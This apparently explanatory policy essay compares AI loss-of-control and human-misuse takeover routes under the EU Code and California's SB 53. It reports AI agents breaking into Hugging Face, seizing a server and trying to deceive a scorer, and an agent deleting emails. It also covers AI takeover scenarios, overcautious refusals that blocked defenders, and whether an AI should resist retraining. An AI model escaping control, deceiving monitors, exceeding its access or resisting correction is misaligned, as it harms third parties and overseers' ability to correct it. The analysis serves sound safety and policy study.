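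SB 53 mentions "loss of control" but never defines it. The closest it comes is the third item, which concerns the model's behavior. The Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company that lost its only login to a running system would therefore have lost control under the Code, even though the system had not evaded anyone.

Neither text requires the loss to be permanent. Stix and colleagues separate three degrees of loss of control: "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain; "bounded", which people can end only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and "strict", such as human extinction. They also quote a bill from the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal that counts an AI system behaving contrary to its instructions as a loss of control, which would include the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Stix and colleagues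 worry that without a clear definition, people will raise false alarms over minor events and sceptics will stop taking the real danger seriously.

### Weapons and culprits

Neither text has a category called misuse, although the introduction to SB 53 mentions "malicious uses and malfunctions". Of the Code's four main risks, only loss of control is a route to catastrophe, in that it identifies who or what causes the harm. The other three are means of causing harm. For example, a terrorist, a misaligned AI or a careless laboratory could each release a pathogen, and the Code's entry on weapons covers accidents as well as attacks.

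SB 53's list mixes means of causing harm with routes to it. The first item combines a means, a weapon, with a route, the model helping someone obtain it. The second combines a kind of act with the condition that nobody is supervising. Only the third is purely a route.

Regulators have good reason to list means, because developers can test for them. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a well-defended network, but they can't learn from the model whether the company's chief executive wants to seize power. The Code requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. Companies' safety frameworks generally assess capabilities too, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Ze Shen Chin, which also notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats weapons, cyberattacks and advanced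 autonomous behaviour as the areas of consensus.

A list of means can leave out the one a culprit uses. Nathan Reeves, for example, takes over the United States with robots, which are neither a pathogen nor a cyberattack.

### Six cases under the two texts

In the table, "covered" means a developer would have to look for this kind of event before it happened. "Broad reading" means the developer would have to do so only under a generous interpretation of the text.

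| Case | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by a developer's leaders | Broad reading, as concentration of power | Broad reading if many people die, otherwise outside |
| AI takeover | Covered, as loss of control | Covered, as evading control |
| Espionage by an AI agent | Covered, as a cyberattack | Outside, because people supervised it |
| July 2026 break-in | Covered, as loss of control | Covered if a worse version could foreseeably reach the threshold |
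| One error shared by many hospitals | Broad reading, as a major accident | Outside |
| Gradual disempowerment | Broad reading, as a risk to society | Outside |

The espionage case gives the oddest result, because SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if it lacks meaningful human oversight, and people approved the main steps of the GTG-1002 attacks. A prosecutor might argue that a quick glance at the results is not meaningful oversight, but would still need to show losses above $1 billion. The law would have fitted the attacks better if the operators had left the agent running unsupervised. This distinction may be justified because the police can already pursue the people behind a supervised hack under ordinary criminal law.

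Most of SB 53 does not cover Reeves's coup, because he is supervising his robots and they obey him. But the robots do evade the control of the army, which is their user, so the third item might apply if more than 50 people died. It would not apply to a bloodless coup, because losing a democracy is neither an injury nor a loss of property. SB 53 also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, so a president could claim the exemption until a court ruled that his orders were illegal.

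The Code does slightly better on coups. Signatories must protect their models against insiders, and the glossary reproduced by the Future of Life Institute includes senior management among them. But these rules are meant to stop theft and unauthorised use, whereas Reeves is authorised to use everything in Project Prometheus.

In the hospital case, an update misplaces decimal points and 100,000 patients die, which is 2,000 times California's threshold. But the model has not helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and a doctor who made the same mistake would not be guilty of murder, which normally requires more than carelessness. The Code lists unreliability as a possible source of risk, but a developer could argue that misplacing a decimal point is not specific to the most advanced models, since weaker ones do it more often. The best reply to this is that 10,000 hospitals would let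 a model write prescriptions only if it were very capable.

Gradual disempowerment is even harder to fit into these categories. The Code's examples include risks to economic security and democratic processes, which partly cover it. But each signatory looks for risks from its own model, and one model's contribution may be too small to notice.

### What a covered risk costs a developer

For each of the four main risks, a company that has signed the Code must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and keep monitoring after release. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most kinds of test. Qualified outsiders must normally run tests too, and the testers need access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and adds a safety margin. If the model's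 risk exceeds that level, the company must not proceed until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from sale.

For any other risk, the company first decides whether the risk is systemic. If it concludes that shared errors in hospitals are not, it skips most of this work. This is the practical problem with relying on a broad reading to cover a danger, since the company would save time and money by reading narrowly. A regulator can object, but only if it identifies the danger on its own.

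The Code's rules for reporting serious incidents cover more cases because they depend on the harm, not its cause. A signatory must report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, in a serious cybersecurity breach within five, in a death within ten and in other serious harm within fifteen. The hospital supplier's developer would have to report the deaths even if it never had to test for the error that caused them.

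For the July break-in, the five-day limit would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI realised its agents were involved, to 25 July, more than a week after the attack ended. The Code's treatment of near misses might have been more useful. A near miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable is a reason for a signatory to reassess its safety framework, and agents had seized control of a server by 5 July. OpenAI restarted the test on 7 July, and might not have done so if it had finished such a reassessment first. However, most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, and the Code is less clear about such models than about those being prepared for the market.

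California's SB 53 mostly requires openness. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. These include the risk that a model gets around oversight, so the law covers the kind of research testing that went wrong in July. But it lets each developer choose its own thresholds.

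Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Since nobody was hurt in July, the break-in would qualify only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents did try to deceive a scorer, but lawyers could argue about whether a scorer counts as monitoring and whether the law's exception for tests designed to bring out such deception applies.

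Other laws apply to cases that neither text covers. A coup is a crime everywhere, and countries regulate medicine. But those laws mostly bind plotters and hospitals rather than the company that trained the model, and that company may be the only one able to find a fault in the model in time.

### A longer list

The simplest way to cover the risks that misuse and loss of control leave out is to add categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include loss of control and "reliability challenges", such as invented information and faulty code. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society, and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the report, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries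 and international bodies.

The hospital error now clearly belongs under reliability. Gradual disempowerment is only partly covered, because the report considers job losses, but its summary of the threat to autonomy is about weaker critical thinking and overreliance on AI, not citizens' loss of bargaining power. Reeves's coup is plainly malicious use, but none of the chapters under that heading is about coups. They cover crime and AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

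The report's terms can also confuse readers who know the EU's. The Code classifies loss of control as a "systemic risk", while the report classifies it as a malfunction and warns in a footnote that the EU uses "systemic" differently. "Malfunction" also describes Agent-4 poorly, because Agent-4 works extremely well at something its makers did not want.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) divide the risks among four causes, which Chin lists as malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The organisational category draws attention to people who meant no harm and could have prevented it. An investigator of the July break-in who used this category would look at the warnings that never reached the people who restarted the test. The race category covers why a company was in such a hurry, which neither legal text addresses.

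One event can have several of these causes, because one can lead to another. A race can make a company careless, and a careless company can release a rogue AI. This overlap is useful to an investigator but awkward in a law that attaches different duties to each category. A company also can't test a model for organisational failure, because the failure isn't in the model.

The Code deals with that problem by making good organisation a duty instead of listing poor organisation as a risk. Signatories must put a senior person who is not also responsible for research or products in charge of monitoring risk. One sign of a healthy culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. A regulator can therefore ask about a company's warning systems without first deciding which catastrophe they might prevent.

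A scientific report can list more risks than a law because it imposes no duties. A law that covered "reliability" would need a threshold, because every model makes errors. California's law already has thresholds of 50 deaths and a billion dollars, and legislators could keep those while deleting the requirement that the model be doing one of three things. The law would then cover the hospital error, as long as it was foreseeable and counted as a single incident. Developers would reasonably object that they cannot anticipate everything their customers do with a model. The law would still not cover a bloodless coup or gradual disempowerment, because either could happen without any deaths.

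### Dimensions instead of categories

A single category can also contain very different events. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, loss of control ranges from accidental to intentional and can involve one AI system or many. It might result from people deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system, or from AI gradually gaining economic, cultural and political influence.

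Chin proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Intent | Harm that somebody meant, or didn't |
| Competency | A model that succeeds at something unwanted, or fails at something wanted |
| Entity | Humans, AI, or both together |
| Polarity | One agent, or several interacting |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades |
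| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to outsiders |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect |

Each answer comes with suggested precautions. Those for intentional harm include checking customers' identities, and those for unintentional harm include investigating the causes of past failures. Biological attacks are classified as intentional and competent, with humans responsible. A sudden AI takeover is also classified as competent, but AI is responsible and the intent may vary.

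The method makes gaps easy to notice. Six of the dimensions have two possible answers and one has three, so there are 2⁶ × 3 = 192 combinations. Chin classifies six risks, including environmental damage and conflict between countries, and none of them is definitely a failure of competence. The hospital error definitely is one, so anyone who went through the dimensions one by one would notice that it was missing, while the Code's list of four main risks doesn't prompt readers to look for it.

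But 192 combinations are far too many to test for, and the dimensions don't show which combinations matter. Classifying a risk is also partly a matter of judgement, as Chin acknowledges. He lists the competency of gradual loss of control as "variable" in one place and "competent" in another, and a court could not base a fine on such a label.

The suggested precautions can also be too general. The coup and the espionage campaign are both intentional and competent, but checking customers' identities would have helped only against the spies, because Reeves isn't a customer. None of the seven dimensions covers whether people could stop the harm once it began, but under the Code, signatories should consider how quickly a risk could unfold and how hard it would be to reverse.

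Dimensions help people find dangers they have overlooked, but a company needs a definite list to know what it must do. Legislators could periodically check the list against the dimensions and add whatever was missing. The experts who led the drafting of the Code have recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on updating SB 53, but the definitions it must review cover frontier models and their developers, not catastrophic risk.

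## Which route deserves more concern

People who take both routes seriously still argue about which deserves more concern, because a government or charity that spends more on one danger usually has less to spend on another. They are often answering different questions, since "deserves more concern" can mean that a route is more likely, that its outcome would be worse, that it could happen sooner, or that extra effort would achieve more there.

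This example uses invented numbers to show how the answers can differ. Suppose an AI takeover has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would destroy everything of value, a loss of 1. Suppose also that a human takeover has a 4 per cent chance and a loss of 0.8, because some of what people care about would survive. The expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the loss, is 0.10 for the AI takeover and 0.032 for the human one. On these numbers, the AI takeover is more likely, worse, and about three times as serious overall.

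But suppose many researchers already work on preventing AI takeover and few on preventing human takeover. Another £1 million might then remove 0.5 per cent of the AI risk or 3 per cent of the human one. The money would reduce the expected loss by 0.00096 (0.032 × 0.03) if spent on preventing human takeover, nearly twice the reduction of 0.0005 (0.10 × 0.005) from spending it on preventing AI takeover.

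In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can replace these invented numbers with real ones. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate from the rules, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe has neither similar past events nor a precise model. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whoever turns out to be right. That is sensible where such policies exist, but funders still have to divide their budgets, and keeping the comparisons separate at least lets them see what they disagree about.

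### Which is likelier

The main reason to expect loss of control is that it can happen without anyone intending harm, so every company that builds a powerful system runs the risk. In July 2026, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody at OpenAI wanted them to.

Human takeover could become the main danger even before developers have largely solved the control problem. Nobody can dominate a country with an AI they can't control at all, but control comes in degrees, and a plotter may need the AI to obey only until opposing generals surrender. The GTG-1002 spies, for example, got useful work out of a model even though it made up passwords.

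The case for worrying more about misuse starts from the fact that people have seized power by force many times. We don't need a theory of how training shapes an AI's aims to expect that somebody will try again. Progress on alignment doesn't reduce this risk and may increase it, because a more obedient AI is more useful to whoever commands it.

How much it hurts depends on the probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that alignment fails and AI systems take over. If alignment succeeds, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody uses the obedient AI to seize power, so the chance of a human takeover is 8 per cent (0.8 × 0.1). Research that halves the chance of alignment failure cuts the risk of an AI takeover by ten percentage points and raises the risk of a human takeover by one, to 9 per cent (0.9 × 0.1). The research is therefore worth doing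 unless a human takeover would be more than ten times as bad as an AI takeover.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives rough estimates in *My AI Opinions*. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the first AI systems people could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30 per cent chance of some other permanent loss, or 24 per cent overall (0.8 × 0.3). The 24 per cent figure is larger, but it includes partly misaligned AI, regimes with abhorrent values, engineered plagues and nuclear war, so it doesn't mean he ranks misuse higher.

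Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also refuses to choose one route. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses has suddenly appeared. The geniuses might have hostile aims of their own, or work as mercenaries for terrorists or a dictator. Even if they were peaceful, they could wreck other countries' economies or change the world too fast for anyone to cope.

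Amodei rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power, because in his experience neat theories about how models will behave are often wrong. Models already develop strange habits for many reasons, and he worries that some may turn out to be both persistent and destructive. For example, a model might conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate the other players. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei caricatures people who are more worried than he is.

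On misuse, Amodei fears established powers substantially more than terrorists. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. By September his emphasis had moved towards loss of control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models. He still listed misuse among the dangers, but according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, both his reasons for slowing down concerned control: AI was increasingly building its own successors, perhaps faster than people could understand them, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

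Narayanan and Kapoor think people overstate the risk from both routes. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has done well on lesser ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

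They argue that the best defences against misuse don't depend on the AI. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the fraud whoever wrote it. They add that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them.

The July break-in weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's point about trust, since nobody had trusted OpenAI's agents with access to Hugging Face. It also partly supports their point about defences, because the agents got in through exposed credentials and security flaws that more careful defenders could have fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a bigger gap because most of the coup scenarios depend on it. They count concentration of power and support for authoritarian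 rule as serious harms, but doubt that these would threaten humanity's existence.

### Which outcome is worse

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) leans toward the view that a human dictator would be worse than a machine with alien aims, which may seem counterintuitive. Davidson presents the argument as a rough research note.

Davidson first explains why he expects future AI systems, on average, to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and selfishness still often benefits them. Developers, by contrast, reward AI models for being kind and honest, and can watch a model far more closely than a society can watch its members.

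But an average person would not take over the world, and perhaps an average AI would not either. A takeover is evidence about the character of whoever carried it out, so the comparison should be between people who would take over and AI systems that would.

This can reverse the result. Suppose we score the values of people and AI systems, with higher scores for better values, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. People average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, with a standard deviation of 3 because nobody knows much about what they will value. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the people who did so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6. The AI systems that seized power would have worse values than the people who did, even though AI systems have better values on average, because their wider spread puts more of them far below −2.

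These scores are invented, but Davidson draws a similar graph and explains why it misleads. Whether somebody seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on their long-term goals. An AI could sincerely want people to flourish and still take over because it expected to run things better. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept correction, but weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

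Another concern about a human takeover is the character of the person who would rule the world, whom Davidson expects to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous, and perhaps vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange aims would have no reason to torture anyone out of spite. He allows that some people are cruel because it gets them something, and might behave better once they had everything. He also worries that a human ruler would make enormous mistakes that a very capable AI would avoid, unless the ruler took the AI's advice.

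Davidson acknowledges a serious weakness in his argument, which is that he is extrapolating from models trained heavily to be pleasant. Future models may spend most of their training on automated tasks, such as writing software, where the reward depends on success. That could give them drives like using resources efficiently and avoiding unnecessary work. An AI with those drives might fill the future with things worthless to people, although Davidson expects some of current models' kindness to survive.

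Davidson also posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, where readers criticized this weakness. One thought he was right only if alignment is easy. Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment would change only the chance of an AI takeover, or also how bad it would be. The commenter answered that it would change both, since training that produces an AI willing to take over will probably also give it worse values. Another reader objected that a capable AI would behave well during training whatever it wanted.

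Several readers thought the risk of extinction decided which route deserved more concern. Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, and most of what people want apart from physical comfort involves other people, such as being loved or feared. A dictator would probably keep some people alive, and they might one day be free. One reader replied that every ruler so far has needed other people, as Hitler needed followers, but a ruler who could replace them with AI companions he liked better might let almost everyone die.

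Others thought some possible outcomes were worse than extinction. People hurt one another for revenge, religion and pleasure, and an AI has little reason to share those motives. A ruler who kept billions of people alive to punish them might be worse than an AI that killed everyone.

Alexander is much less worried about human rulers. He thinks things would probably go fine even after most successful coups, because a secure dictator in a world of plenty would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people aren't that sadistic. He adds that as people spread to other stars, most would live beyond the dictator's reach. A LessWrong reader had already answered a similar argument by asking why someone so fond of power would let other people have the stars instead of sending machines to claim them first.

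Much of this disagreement comes from how people rank extinction against a long tyranny, which more facts about AI would not settle. Davidson's argument undermines the assumption that a human takeover must be milder than an AI takeover. But it doesn't come close to showing that a human takeover would be ten times as bad, which is roughly how bad it would have to be for alignment research to be harmful, given the invented numbers above.

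### Which could come sooner

Both routes have already occurred on a small scale, misuse in the GTG-1002 attacks of 2025 and loss of control in the Hugging Face break-in a year later. Deadlier misuse has been harder to achieve. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* relays a *Washington Post* report that militants in northern Yemen used Claude's coding tools to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude blocked many of their requests but answered some. When a test rocket failed, they asked Claude what had gone wrong. They never got the weapons to work.

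Biological weapons are the usual example of misuse that could kill millions without any takeover. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial from February 2026, tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work. In the trial, 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

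That is mildly reassuring, but these percentages represent only four people in one group and five in the other. With numbers this small, the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, or how much the stronger models of 2026 could help a beginner.

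The result does fit Kapoor and Narayanan's argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that information is only part of what an attacker needs. The attacker also has to buy materials, get access to specialised equipment and learn skills that are hard to pick up from text. Governments can make each of those steps harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

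A takeover of a whole country, by people or by AI, would need far more capable systems. Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge work by 2034. He thinks it equally likely that, within ten years of reaching that point, people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. These dates give little reason to expect one kind of takeover before the other, because similar systems would make both possible.

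Whether a danger gives warning may matter more than when it arrives. Failed rockets, clumsy hacking and agents as conspicuous as those that attacked Hugging Face give governments time to react. A scheming AI or an official who had planted a hidden loyalty would try to give no warning. Alexander sees only a 50 per cent chance that, before it is too late to stop a hostile AI, an AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. Dangers that may come without warning require early preparation, even if they are decades away.

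### Where extra effort would achieve most

In February 2026, the organisers of a private summit on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, asked attendees which problems deserved more resources. Fifty-nine people agreed to make their answers public. They rated each danger from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more effort). Human takeover with the help of AI scored highest, averaging +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

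The negative score came almost entirely from people who expected AI that could do most jobs to arrive after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more on misalignment. The scores don't measure which danger respondents thought was more likely or worse, because the question was about changes to current spending. One respondent considered all the problems extremely important and scored them mainly by how neglected they seemed.

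Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected to treating the poll result as the view of the field's leaders. He argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a cluster of ideas. The organisers had then recommended memos by prominent members of that cluster, some of which called for more work on human takeover, and polled the readers. He guessed that the group represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also found the question ambiguous, since anyone who imagined a fixed budget could rate one danger higher only by rating another lower.

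An organiser replied that attendees had voted heavily for the memos themselves, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. This is a fair reply about the memos, but it doesn't address the invitations. The survey is decent evidence that one influential group thinks human takeover is neglected, but weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

Work on a problem isn't effective just because the problem is neglected. Alexander thinks a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would lower the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team that its company treats as an afterthought. If he is roughly right, improving the teams at the leading companies could be worth more than starting work on a neglected problem, even though many people already work on alignment.

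Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a reason to concentrate on developers for both routes. Whether somebody can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects it, and on whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. Concentrating on developers addresses the risks from terrorists and misaligned models well, but it doesn't address the risk of a coup by the developer's own chief executive, which is one of the scenarios in the coup research. Money for outside auditors, courts and legislatures would do more to reduce that risk.

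### When a remedy for one makes the other worse

Many precautions help against both misuse and loss of control. Better security for a model's weights makes it harder for people to steal the model and use it to gain power, and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Regardless of how AI develops, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents and building early-warning systems.

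Other precautions conflict, most obviously those that affect how many organisations have the strongest AI. If only a few do, governments can watch them closely and have fewer places to search for a system out of control. But those few would also have the exclusive access that made Nathan Reeves's coup possible. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when many products depend on one model, a single flaw affects them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would also have the deep access to advanced models that safety work requires.

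Their alternative is to encourage competition and let developers release models that anyone can download. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they want governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government that bans new releases still can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. A country that starts with concentration could open up later, if the people in charge still allowed it.

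Keeping dangerous AI abilities in a few hands may not work for long enough to justify the drawbacks. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce for longer, governments would have to restrict what companies and researchers may publish, and would need more powers as the technology became cheaper. Officials could abuse those powers. A delay of a few months might still be useful if hospitals and power companies used it to repair their systems.

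Amodei wants to concentrate AI among democracies. He would deny advanced chips to China and give democratic governments AI for defence, making it less likely that China, the government he fears most, pulls ahead. But democracies come second on his list of dangers. He compares them to an immune system, which the body needs but which can attack it, and he would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. The chip policy could also hinder the cooperation he called for in September, since China may be less willing to agree to limits on AI with countries trying to stay ahead of it.

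Safeguards inside a model involve a similar trade-off. A model that refuses anything resembling an attack hinders defenders as well as criminals, as Hugging Face's staff discovered when commercial models would not read the log of the break-in. Developers could let the model see more about its users, such as their search history, so that it could judge their intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks the basic security rule that a program should have only the access it needs. The extra access would expose private data to theft, and an AI that escaped control would start with more information and access.

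The hardest choice is how an AI should respond to a bad order from its owner. If it always obeys, engineers can correct its faults, but a president can turn it against the legislature. If it acts on its own judgement of what is right, it might stop a coup, but it might also resist the engineers when its judgement is wrong. A compromise is to train it to refuse orders it considers illegitimate but never to resist shutdown or retraining. But somebody like Reeves, who controls the training, could then retrain any system that refused.
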